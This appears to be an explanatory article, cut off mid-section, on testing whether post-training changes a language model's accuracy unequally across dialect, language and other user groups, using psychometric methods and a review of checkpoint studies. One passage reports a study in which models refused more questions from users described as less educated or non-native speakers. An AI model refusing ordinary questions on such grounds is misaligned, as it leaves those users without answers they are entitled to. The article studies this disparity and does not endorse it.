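# How to test whether post-training changed a model's capabilities unequally across groups of users

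## What the question is and the measurement terms it needs

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it has three main kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to produce the kind that people (or another model) preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a judge grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To measure the effect of a stage of post-training, a developer compares two checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved before and after that stage.

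Evaluations of post-training usually compare a model's average accuracy before and after. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of everyday questions correctly, whether they are written in Standard American English or another dialect, and post-training raises the overall figure to 70%. Four fifths of the questions are in the standard dialect, and accuracy on those rises to 72%, while accuracy on the rest rises only to 62%. The average gain of ten points is correct, but it doesn't show that writers of other dialects gained only two.

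Those numbers are invented, but *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) reports a real case of uneven gains. Researchers tuned three small models to write mental health support, using supervised fine-tuning alone and with preference tuning added, and scored the results for five kinds of Reddit community. Scores generally rose, except for one model in two of the five categories. Average gains were largest for psychosis and anxiety communities and for coping and therapy communities, and smallest for mood disorder communities once the researchers set aside one outlier. Gains for trauma and abuse communities were smaller and varied by model. The researchers suggest this is because support for trauma often consists of validation and shared experience, which are less likely to appear as explicit coping strategies that the scoring can detect. If that is right, part of the unevenness comes from the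 measurement and is weak evidence about the models themselves.

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other psychological traits, has long dealt with a similar problem. Test makers want to know whether an exam question is harder for, for example, non-native speakers than for native speakers who are equally good at the subject. They developed two sets of methods to find out. Differential item functioning analysis examines each question separately, while invariance testing compares how a whole test works across groups. Halpin treats them as different approaches to the same issue in *Part 2*, a set of workshop slides.

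Capability here means whether the model gets things right for a group of users, which is separate from the style of its replies. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li et al., 2026) followed ten families of open models through post-training and found that it made replies to informal writers more standard in their English. This finding doesn't show whether the replies became more or less correct.

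### A gap, a gap change and an odd item

A user group is a set of users who share a feature, such as a dialect, language, level of education or country. An item is one test question or task together with its scoring rule. To test how well a model serves a group, an evaluator phrases each item as a member of that group would, for example in the group's dialect. The result is called the item's group version. By convention, the reference group is the standard of comparison, and the focal group is the one whose treatment is in question.

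The gap is the difference in the model's performance between two groups at one checkpoint. The gap change is the gap after post-training minus the gap before it, which economists call a difference in differences. In the dialect example, the gap went from 0 to 10 points, so the gap change is 10 points.

A gap, a change in a gap, and particular items that function differently for one group are separate findings, and one is not evidence for another. The invented cases below show why. Gaps are in percentage points, reference group minus focal group.

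| Case | Reference group, before → after | Focal group, before → after | Gap, before → after | Gap change | Items that behave differently for one group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gap | 50% → 60% | 40% → 50% | 10 → 10 | 0 | No |
| Closed gap | 60% → 70% | 40% → 70% | 20 → 0 | −20 | No |
| Cancelling items | 50% → 60% | 50% → 60% | 0 → 0 | 0 | Yes |

An audit of the final checkpoint alone would find the steady gap and might well blame post-training for it, although post-training helped both groups equally. The same audit would find nothing in the case of the closed gap, where post-training did three times as much for the focal group as for the reference group. (A gap change does require a gap at one of the two checkpoints, but it need not be the one that users will meet.)

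Differences between groups on individual items can cancel in the average. Suppose that after post-training, the model scores 70% for the reference group and 50% for the focal group on half of the items, and the reverse on the other half, so both groups average 60%. A focal-group user whose questions all resemble the first half still gets worse results than that average indicates. Briggs's online tutorial, *Differential Item Functioning*, warns about this cancellation and about the opposite case, where the differences all favor the same group and add up across the test.

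### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Saying that an item "behaves differently" requires a model of how items normally behave. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of such models, which calculate the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The simplest is the Rasch model.

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. A test-taker of ability 1.5 who meets an item of difficulty 0.5 has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. The units are log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the success rate. A rate of 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which matches the difference between 1.5 and 0.5.

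Some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter for each item to account for this.

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

With a discrimination of 2, the test-taker in the example has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), about 88%. Someone whose ability lies one unit below the difficulty has a chance of 12%, against 27% under the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that if the Rasch model holds, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability in the responses, so a plain accuracy figure loses none of it. If items differ in discrimination, it also matters which ones the test-taker got right.

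### Invariance, impact and differential item functioning

Measurement invariance is the condition that test-takers of equal ability have equal chances on every item, whatever their group.

P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

The bar means "given". Once you know a test-taker's ability, also knowing their group doesn't improve the prediction. Brown (2012) credits this formulation to the psychometricians Mellenbergh and Meredith. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. They argue that when it fails, either the test is flawed or what it is meant to measure differs between the groups.

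Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a failure of invariance in one item: its difficulty or its discrimination differs between groups at equal ability. DIF is easy to confuse with what psychometricians call impact, a true difference in ability between the groups. Briggs gives the example of an item that 62% of males and 48% of females answer correctly. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that everyone within a group has the same ability. In log-odds the two rates are 0.49 and −0.08, which is a difference of 0.57. Under the Rasch model, that is what an evaluator would see if the males were 0.57 better at the subject and the item were equally difficult for everybody. It is also what an evaluator would see if the two groups were equally good and the item were 0.57 more difficult for females. The first explanation is pure impact and the second is pure DIF, and the success rates on this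 item cannot separate them. (Briggs uses "item impact" for the raw difference in success rates, whatever its cause. The narrower sense used here is that of Halpin and of Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the field.)

So a group's lower score is not in itself DIF. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) notes that, on AI safety tests, one developer's models may be safer on average than another's without any item functioning differently. DIF also does not prove that an item is unfair, since the item may draw on a second skill that belongs in the test. Briggs treats DIF as necessary but not sufficient for item bias.

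DIF takes two forms. In uniform DIF, one group has the same advantage in log-odds at every level of ability. In one of Briggs's illustrations, an item has a discrimination of 1.2 in both groups, but a difficulty of 0 for the reference group and 0.8 for the focal group. At ability 0, the chance of a correct answer is 50% for the reference group and 28% for the focal group; at ability 1, it is 77% and 56%. The difference in log-odds is 0.96 at both levels.

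In non-uniform DIF, the discrimination differs between groups, so the size of the advantage depends on ability, and its direction may too. In Briggs's example, both groups have a difficulty of 0, but the discrimination is 1.5 for the reference group and 0.6 for the focal group. The reference group leads by 82% to 65% at ability 1, and the focal group leads by 35% to 18% at ability −1. Briggs defines non-uniform DIF by this crossing of the curves, while Wallin and Huang point out that the curves need not cross within the range of ability that matters. Under the two-parameter model, curves with different discriminations always cross somewhere, but possibly at an ability no test-taker has.

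Non-uniform DIF is a particular problem when the test-taker is improving. For the same item, suppose post-training raises the model's ability from −1 to 1 for both groups. The item goes from favouring the focal group by 17 points to favouring the reference group by 17 points. An evaluator who looked only at success rates on this item would report a large change in the gap between groups, even though ability was equal across the groups at both checkpoints and the item's difficulty and discrimination stayed fixed.

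### What anchor items are for

A longer test does not by itself separate impact from DIF. Wallin and Huang show that, under the Rasch model, adding the same amount to the ability of everyone in the focal group and to the difficulty of every item for that group leaves every predicted answer unchanged. The data therefore fit "the focal group is less able", "every item is harder for the focal group", and any mixture of the two equally well.

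Anchor items are items that the analyst assumes function the same way in all groups. The analyst therefore treats any difference between the groups on these items as a difference in ability. This puts the groups on one scale, and the analyst can then check the remaining items for DIF.

The assumption can be wrong, as Wallin and Huang show in an example with five Rasch items. The first three are equally difficult for both groups, the fourth is 0.6 easier for the focal group, and the fifth is 0.8 easier. An analyst who picks the fifth item as the anchor will overestimate the focal group's average ability by 0.8. The first three items will then look 0.8 too hard for the focal group, the fourth will look 0.2 too hard, and the anchor will look equally difficult for both groups. The responses cannot reveal the error, because the mistaken description fits them exactly as well as the true one. In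 a study of post-training, a bad anchor can therefore create a false difference in capability or hide a real one. Halpin describes the problem as circular, since an analyst must know which items are free of DIF before testing for DIF, and every method of choosing anchors needs some further assumption to avoid this.

### When the examinee is a model

In human testing, the examinee belongs to a group, so a non-native speaker's answers count toward the results for non-native speakers. A language model is also an examinee, but it belongs to none of the groups being compared. Those groups consist of its users, such as speakers of Nigerian English or school leavers in Peru.

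Much of the work that applies DIF to AI treats models as the test takers and sorts them into groups, as is done with people in human testing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the textbook, proposes grouping models by family, architecture or type of training. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic on a test of refusing harmful requests, after matching them on overall tendency to refuse. This design can reveal items that favour one developer's models, but it does not include users.

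Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, come closer. They gave 102 models the same 250 mathematics problems in each of 11 languages and treated the languages as the groups, with English as the reference. Every model appears in every group, which no human examinee could do. They also used anchor items to avoid assuming that the models are equally able in every language. This design suits user groups well. "Ability" then means the model's ability when serving a given group, so one checkpoint has a separate ability for each group.

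The evaluator here mainly wants to measure impact, a real difference in how well the model can help two groups of people. The maker of a human exam looks for DIF and controls for impact. DIF still matters here because it can distort the measurement of impact and can help identify which tasks are responsible for the difference.

Applying IRT to models also changes what counts as a sample. IRT was built for large numbers of examinees, but a study of one post-training stage may have only two, the checkpoints before and after it. People remember questions and get tired, whereas an evaluator can give a model the same item many times independently and so estimate its chance of a correct answer directly, as the AIMS Lab's chapter on models explains. But *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that repeated questions to one fixed model reduce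 noise without adding independent respondents. A thousand runs may give a precise estimate of how a checkpoint does on an item but little information about how that item behaves across models.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* treats supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as interventions on the causes of an ability, a kind of control that researchers who test people rarely have. These interventions can also disrupt the measurement. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a model tuned on legal questions, which will score better on a broad benchmark with many legal items, though it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence had risen. They conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance between models tuned to different degrees on different data. The checkpoints before and after a post-training stage are such a pair. Invariance can therefore fail between user groups,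 between checkpoints, or both, and each kind of failure can be mistaken for a change in capability.

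## What studies have found when they compared groups before and after tuning

Many studies of user groups score only the finished model, so they can show a gap between groups but not whether tuning changed it. Other studies have compared checkpoints from before and after tuning for speakers of different dialects and languages. Their results imply that the gap changed by anywhere from under 2 to about 20 percentage points.

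### Dialects of English

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested nine open models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Two were base models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Three had gone through supervised fine-tuning, and four had gone through supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning.

One test used MD3, a collection of transcripts in which pairs of speakers from the United States, India or Nigeria play a word-guessing game. One player gives hints for a secret word and must avoid certain related words. The researchers kept only the games the human partner had solved, cut each transcript just before the right guess, and asked the model for the word. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the secret word and none of the forbidden ones.

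Before tuning, the Llama model solved about 5% of the games and the Mistral model about 8%, and scores differed by only about one point between dialects. After tuning, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, which raised scores in every dialect but most for Americans. As a check, the researchers also tested Yi, a Chinese model whose chat version had only supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the gains in percentage points and the resulting changes in the gap.

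| Checkpoints compared | US gain | Nigerian gain | Indian gain | Gap change, US minus Nigerian | Gap change, US minus Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral → Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| Mistral → OpenChat | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 | 8.4 | 16.0 |
| Yi → Yi Chat | 4.0 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 1.6 | −3.4 |

The large Mistral figures may not mean that fine-tuning improved the model's grasp of American English more than its grasp of Indian English. A base model that solves 8% of games fails at easy and hard ones alike, so its scores can hide differences that already exist between groups. Fine-tuning may have exposed those differences by making the model attempt the task properly for everyone. Answer format can also affect scores. A tuned Qwen model at first scored worse than its base because it explained its guesses and exceeded a ten-token limit. The three groups also played different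 games. If the Indian games were harder, the difference would show only once the model could solve a fair number of games, and it would then look like a change in the gap between groups.

Preference tuning added little. It significantly raised the American score in Zephyr, which is built on Mistral SFT, but changed no score significantly in Starling, which is built on OpenChat. *DiaLLM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models adapted to English dialects in stages. Further pretraining disrupted the models' general benchmark scores, supervised fine-tuning produced most of the recovery, and no later method reliably improved on it. The later stages still changed individual scores, sometimes sharply and in opposite directions for different models. Evaluators therefore have reason to test each stage separately, because comparing only the first and last checkpoints would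 combine the large effect of supervised fine-tuning with the generally smaller and less consistent effects of later stages.

The make-up of the training data might explain the American advantage. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), Nayeem and Rafiei counted matched American and British forms in 21 public post-training datasets. About 76% of the 28.9 million occurrences were American, and American forms were the majority in every dataset. Schools and governments in India and Nigeria largely inherited British conventions, so the English used there is probably scarcer in this data too. But the study didn't test whether models answer any group correctly, so it is still a guess that scarcer data widens the gap.

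### Languages other than English

Ryan and colleagues also gave the models two reading tests in nine languages. In the first, the model chose among four answers to a question about a passage. Tuning raised these scores significantly in most languages and lowered none significantly. In the second, the model had to extract the answer from the passage. Tülu (the Llama-based model) and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr's scores fell significantly in six of the nine. Every chat model got worse at extracting answers in Bengali, with drops ranging from 0.8% for Starling to 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat.

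The researchers attribute these results to the languages in the fine-tuning data. Tülu's developers meant to build an English model, but 13.1% of its fine-tuning data was in other languages. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English. Bengali was almost absent from both, with 71 examples out of about 1.3 million in Tülu's data and none in Zephyr's.

This explanation fits the contrast between Tülu and Zephyr better than it fits individual languages. Of the nine languages tested, only English, Korean, Russian and Indonesian are among the ten most common in Tülu's data, yet Tülu improved in all nine on the multiple-choice test. The 71 Bengali examples are unlikely to explain the gain in Bengali, nor would so few explain why Bengali fell by 8.2% on the other test. Tülu and Zephyr also differ in their base model and in much else about their data. Ryan and colleagues worked with released checkpoints, so they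 could not vary the language mix alone.

Later experiments did vary it. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on worked mathematics solutions in six languages. They tuned other copies on English alone, or on one of the other five languages alone. On their measure of correctness in English, the score fell from 86.2% to 74.1% after six-language tuning, to 74.5% after English-only tuning, and to between 73.7% and 76.2% after tuning on a single other language. The mixture of languages therefore did not cause the loss. The researchers think it more likely that the new solutions displaced some of the mathematical training the model had already received. A fall in Bengali, likewise, need not come from a lack of Bengali. (The copies differed in the amount of data and some training settings, so the comparison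 is not exact.)

*Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that users gain in proportion to the data in their own language. Researchers tuned a model on preference pairs in English, Finnish, or both. English pairs alone raised the model's instruction-following score by about 3 points in English and somewhat in Finnish. Finnish pairs alone helped less in both languages. The language mix of the tuning data can help an evaluator decide which groups to examine, but it can't predict how much each group will gain.

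The largest gap change in these studies was in how often a model failed to finish its answers. Before tuning, Li and colleagues' model left 6.8% of its answers unfinished in English and 4.7% in the other five languages. After fine-tuning on all six languages, it left 3.2% unfinished in English and an average of 21.1% in the others, mainly because it fell into repetitive loops. The gap moved by 20 points, from 2.1 points in favour of the other languages to 17.9 points against them. Reinforcement learning then cut the failures in the other languages to 0.5%.

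Whether the fine-tuning helped non-English users depends on whether they needed only the final answer or also reasoning they could follow. The share of correct final answers in the five languages fell from 76.2% to 61.4%. But the original model often wrote its reasoning in English when the problem was in Spanish, French or Arabic. The share of answers that were correct, complete and reasoned in the user's language rose from 28.6% to 60.2%.

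Li and colleagues used only 70 problems and trained each model once. The original model solved 92.9% of the English problems in at least one of 16 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 85.7% to 98.6%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of problems, and more attempts at each problem would not reduce that part. A study this size can detect a 20-point change in the gap but would probably miss a 3-point change.

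Two other checkpoint comparisons provide less evidence about gaps between groups. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a Qwen model tuned to reason in a low-resource language scored 94.4% on English questions, 0.4 points above its base, so tuning for one language need not harm another. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to be safer in six languages. Harmful outputs fell by 54.7% overall and by at least 37% in each language. In judged comparisons of general quality, the tuned model won 71% of the time against its base, but that figure is an average over all six languages.

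### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Developers often save money by tuning a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the correction is the product of a d × r matrix and an r × k matrix, where r is small. If the weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With so few numbers to adjust, the model might fit the majority but fit smaller groups poorly. Researchers had already found this effect with pruning, which removes weights from a model, and with training that adds noise to protect privacy.

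Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on hate speech detection, face classification, translation and text completion. They found that LoRA did not consistently treat subgroups less fairly. In face classification, LoRA looked less fair with a weaker image model, including lower accuracy in judging the age of Black faces, but the difference disappeared with a stronger model. The choice of LoRA's rank, r, also made little difference.

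This is reassuring about LoRA but is little evidence of how tuning changes gaps between groups. The study compares two ways of tuning more than it compares a model before and after, and its groups are mostly people who appear in the data, such as the targets of hateful posts, rather than the model's users. Some groups were also too small to show modest differences. The religion dataset had 6,081 texts, and each test set contained a fifth of them, about 1,200, divided among several religions, so a difference of a few points for one religion would be hard to detect. Ding and colleagues also found that language models of this size can strongly favour particular answer tokens whatever the question, and that reordering the options did not remove the problem. In a multiple-choice test, this preference can look like unequal treatment.

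### Users who state a name, education or nationality

A model can also answer the same question differently depending on the information it has about the user. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* by giving models identical requests with different user names. They found no significant differences in response quality, such as accuracy or clarity, between names associated with different genders or races. They also compared harmful stereotyping in the final models with checkpoints from before reinforcement learning. Across four models and several tasks, this bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the final models.

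One of their examples shows how a difference can disappear because the model has learned to answer the question. When asked "What is 44:4", a model before reinforcement learning gave "Melissa" an answer about infants and "Anthony" one about chromosomes. The final model gave both the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11. One pair of answers doesn't establish a pattern, and the main before-and-after result concerns stereotypes, not accuracy. Swapping names also leaves the wording of the request unchanged, so, as the researchers point out, it misses any bias that comes from how different groups write or what they ask about.

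Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies before questions on science and common misconceptions. The users described varied in education, English proficiency and country. All three models tested were significantly less accurate on the misconceptions questions when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography. The drops on the science questions were smaller and not always significant.

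Part of the difference came from refusals. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. Llama 3 refused about 2% in both cases, and GPT-4 hardly ever refused. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may make a model less likely to answer people it might misinform. If so, post-training would have caused the gap, but they tested only finished models, so they can't confirm this. They also warn that their invented biographies may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. To test the explanation, an evaluator would run the same biographies on the checkpoints before and after preference tuning and count wrong answers and refusals separately.

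### Reward models and what they pass on

One common form of preference tuning uses a reward model, trained on people's choices between answers, to score the language model's answers. If the reward model scores text in some dialect inaccurately, it could steer training wrongly for that dialect's speakers.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested how often 17 finished reward models picked the better of two answers in mainstream American English and in African American English. They did so about 4 percentage points less often in African American English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

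The dialect texts in that test came from translation rules, which may have affected the result. In a second test, the researchers compared the raw scores for matching texts in the two varieties. All 17 reward models gave higher scores to the mainstream version when rules had produced the dialect version. When people had written both versions, 11 of the 17 gave the African American English texts higher scores on average, though the difference was not significant for two of those. The researchers could not repeat the accuracy test on the human-written texts because these had no better and worse answers to choose between.

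In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems and correct answers, with the problems written in either standard or African American English. On average, rewards were higher when algorithm problems were in standard English and when logic and planning problems were in African American English, though all the differences were small. Because the direction of the difference varied by task, "reward models penalise African American English" is too simple as a starting hypothesis.

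*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one reward model predicted the choices of users in seven countries. Its accuracy ranged from 51.6% for Mexico, barely above chance, to 64.1% for South Africa. The researchers then trained a separate model for each country, so there is no single tuned model whose gaps between countries can be compared with these.

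A biased reward model does not always produce a biased language model. Ryan and colleagues found that Starling's reward model ranked countries much as US citizens do. The Starling language model, trained with that reward model, did not share this ranking, and its own stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. The researchers think this is because questions about countries were probably rare in preference tuning, so the reward model had little chance to change the language model's answers to them.

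Kou and colleagues found features of non-standard dialects in under 1% of the prompts in two preference datasets. In all ten model families, preference tuning favoured replies that matched a user's British or Australian spelling over replies that matched a user's African American English or Singlish, after adjusting for how likely each reply was before tuning. This result concerns style, but it shows that preference tuning can affect groups differently even when few prompts come from them. *Aligning to What?* (2025) measured covert dialect bias before and after preference tuning, and found that most of Mistral's scores did not change significantly and that Llama 3's were slightly easier to shift.

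### How small a change to plan for

A sensible target for an evaluator is to be able to detect a gap change of about 3 points. The changes of 8 to 20 points in the checkpoint comparisons are a poor basis for a target because they come from a test on which the base model scored near zero and from a failure that reinforcement learning later removed. Gaps in finished models are often smaller. Yang found that nine tuned models lost an average of 3.1 points of accuracy when reasoning problems were in African American English. The gap change would be 3.1 points if post-training had created that whole gap, and smaller if pretraining had created some of it. Pretraining probably did contribute, since Yang also found that all nine base models predicted African American English text less well than standard text.

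That target requires a large test. Suppose success rates are near 50% and each of the four rates used to calculate a gap change comes from n separate items. Each rate has a variance of 0.25/n, so the standard error of the gap change is about 1/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a change of 16 points therefore takes about 300 items per group at each checkpoint, and detecting a change of 3 points takes about 8,700. Evaluators can reduce these numbers by giving both checkpoints the same items and matching the items across groups.

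The table lists the main studies, with gaps and gap changes in percentage points unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Compares checkpoints? | Groups | Size of gap or gap change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues, dialogues | Yes | US, Nigerian and Indian English | Gap change of 8 to 16 in Mistral models, −3 to 2 in Yi | Base scores near zero; different games for each group |
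| Ryan and colleagues, reading tests | Yes | Nine languages | Mostly gains; Bengali down 0.8% to 12.7% on one test | Models differ in more than language mix |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | English and five other languages | Gap change of 20 in unfinished answers | 70 problems; one training run per model |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | Yes | Six languages | Harmful outputs down at least 37% across languages | Quality result averages over languages |
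| *DiaLLM* | Yes | Varieties of English | Small, inconsistent shifts after supervised fine-tuning | Results differ by model and benchmark |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Yes, for stereotypes | Names associated with gender and race | Bias 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning | Misses differences in how groups write |
| Ding and colleagues | Mainly compares two tuning methods | Mostly people in the data | No consistent difference | Groups are not users; some are small |
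| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | No | Stated education, English proficiency and country | Refusals of 11% against 3.6% in one model | Invented biographies may exaggerate |
| Mire and colleagues | No | Mainstream and African American English | Gap of 4 in reward model accuracy | Rule-based translation |
| Yang | No, for accuracy | Standard and African American English | Gap of 3.1 in accuracy | Cannot separate pretraining from post-training |
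| Oh and colleagues | No shared tuned model | Users in seven countries | Reward model accuracy from 51.6% to 64.1% | Separate tuned model for each country |

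## Choosing the scale on which gains are compared

Before saying that one group gained more than another, an evaluator must decide what counts as an equal gain. Evaluators usually measure gains in percentage points, but other units can give the opposite answer. In an invented example, post-training raises a model's success rate from 80% to 90% for group A and from 40% to 52% for group B. Group B gained more in percentage points (12 versus 10), but group A's failure rate fell by half while group B's fell by a fifth.

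| Scale | Group A's gain | Group B's gain | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 12 | B |
| Relative rise in correct answers | 12.5% | 30% | B |
| Relative fall in errors | 50% | 20% | A |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 0.49 | A |

Group A's log-odds gain is ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.8/0.2), or 2.20 − 1.39. The gap between the groups narrows from 40 percentage points to 38, but widens from 1.79 to 2.12 in log-odds. The two relative measures also disagree, so an evaluator who reports a ratio must state whether it counts errors or correct answers. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* warns that relative inequality in health likewise depends on whether researchers count the sick or the well.

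Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example of two gains that are equal on one scale but not on another. On a 100 km drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

### Floors and ceilings

Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the same increase in capability changes the rate less near either end. Group A started at 80% and could have gained at most 20 points, while group B started at 40% and could have gained up to 60. Log-odds have no such limits, and on that scale going from 50% to 51% is a gain of 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% is a gain of 0.70.

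Log-odds correctly account for a test's limits only if its real floor is 0% and its ceiling is 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%. Suppose that on such a test group A goes from 80% to 90% and group B from 30% to 40%. The log-odds gains are 0.81 for A and 0.44 for B. But a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest will score k + 0.25 × (1 − k). By this formula, k rose from 73% to 87% for group A and from 7% to 20% for group B. In the log-odds of k, A gained 0.86 and B gained 1.25, so allowing for guessing reverses which group gained more.

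Errors in the answer key also lower the ceiling. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and ordinary log-odds understate gains close to that ceiling.

### Which differences survive a change of scale

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. A gap change is an interaction between post-training and user group. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) used an invented memory experiment to explain why many interactions are hard to interpret. People try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions, and recall drops more in one condition than in the other. The chance of recall is only an indirect measure of how much information remains in memory, so the larger drop doesn't show that forgetting was faster in that condition. Loftus drew four rising curves that could relate the chance of recall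 to the information remaining. Under two of them, forgetting was faster in the condition with the larger drop. Under the third it was equally fast in both, and under the fourth it was slower.

A success rate is also an indirect measure of capability. If an evaluator knows only that a higher rate means more capability, any monotone rescaling (one that keeps the scores in the same order) fits the data as well as the original scale. A gap change that reverses under such a rescaling is therefore weak evidence that capability changed unequally. Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction removable if some monotone rescaling makes it disappear. The interaction in the example of groups A and B is removable. One group moved between 40% and 52% and the other between 80% and 90%. Because these ranges don't overlap, a monotone rescaling can stretch either one by any amount, including enough to make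 the two changes equal.

Some differences between groups' gains remain under every monotone rescaling. This happens when post-training improves results for one group and worsens them for another. It also happens when a group starts behind and finishes ahead, since its gain then spans the other group's whole gain and more. The unfinished answers that Li and colleagues counted meet both conditions. English started with more of them than the other languages, but after fine-tuning they became rarer in English and more common in the others, leaving English with fewer.

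Such clear cases may be rare. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions published in one year of a journal on ageing and classified only four as nonremovable.

With three groups and three checkpoints, an evaluator can sometimes rule out equal gains even when no group overtakes another. The rates below come from an example by Loftus, with the labels changed.

| Group | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning |
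|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| P | 10% | 35% | 55% |

No scale makes the three groups' gains equal at each stage. If one did, each group's lead over another would stay the same throughout. After fine-tuning, R (70%) is already above the level Q reaches after preference tuning (65%), so R's lead over Q would have to be larger than the gain from preference tuning. In the base model, Q (45%) is above the level P reaches after fine-tuning (35%), so Q's lead over P would have to be larger than the gain from fine-tuning. R's lead over P would then be larger than both gains combined, which would put R's starting level above P's final level. But R starts at 50% and P finishes at 55%.

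A finding of equal gains can depend on the scale too. Gains from 85% to 95% and from 45% to 55% are equal in points, but in log-odds they are 1.21 and 0.40. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, studied a related problem in economics. Economists who use a difference in differences assume that, without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Roth and Sant'Anna proved that this can hold on every monotone scale essentially only in three situations: the groups are as alike as if someone had assigned them at random, outcomes would have stayed stable over time, or the population divides into one part of each kind. User groups often start at different levels, and post-training is meant to change scores, so evaluators should not expect equal gains on one scale to be equal on all. (The problem disappears if the analyst rescales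 single right-or-wrong answers, because that only relabels two values. Log-odds rescale the success rate, so the problem remains.)

### How much a trend can depend on the scale

Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, measured how far rescaling could change a well-known result. On the official scale of one American reading test, the gap between white and black children grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. They searched for monotone rescalings that made this growth as small or as large as possible. On one scale the gap shrank from 0.24 to 0.06, and on another it grew from 0.05 to 0.63.

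These extreme scales are odd. They are close to staircases, with scores nearly constant on each step and large jumps between steps. But Bond and Lang also tried a scale with a better justification, choosing the one on which kindergarten reading scores correlated best with the children's earlier vocabulary scores. It barely changed the kindergarten gap, yet by third grade the gap had fallen slightly, from 0.24 to 0.19. A modest and defensible rescaling was enough to remove the growth. (About 18% of the third graders scored above the highest kindergarten score, so the kindergarten data gave little guidance on how to scale the top of the range.)

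The dialect results of Ryan and colleagues depend less on the choice of scale. With the base Mistral model's 8% as the baseline for every dialect, the log-odds gains of Mistral SFT are roughly 1.9 for American English, 1.5 for Nigerian English and 1.2 for Indian English. For OpenChat they are 2.2, 1.9 and 1.5, in the same order. The dialects rank the same way when gains are measured in percentage points, as they must on any monotone scale when all groups start from the same baseline.

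But the groups may not have started at exactly the same level. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on two conditions being truly equal, which a non-significant difference does not prove. Here the baselines differed by about one point. The log-odds gains would have matched if the Indian English baseline had been about 3% and the American one still 8%, but a difference that large would probably have been noticed.

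The gains therefore rank in the same order in both points and log-odds, although scores this close to the floor may still mask differences in capability from before tuning.

### The case for each scale

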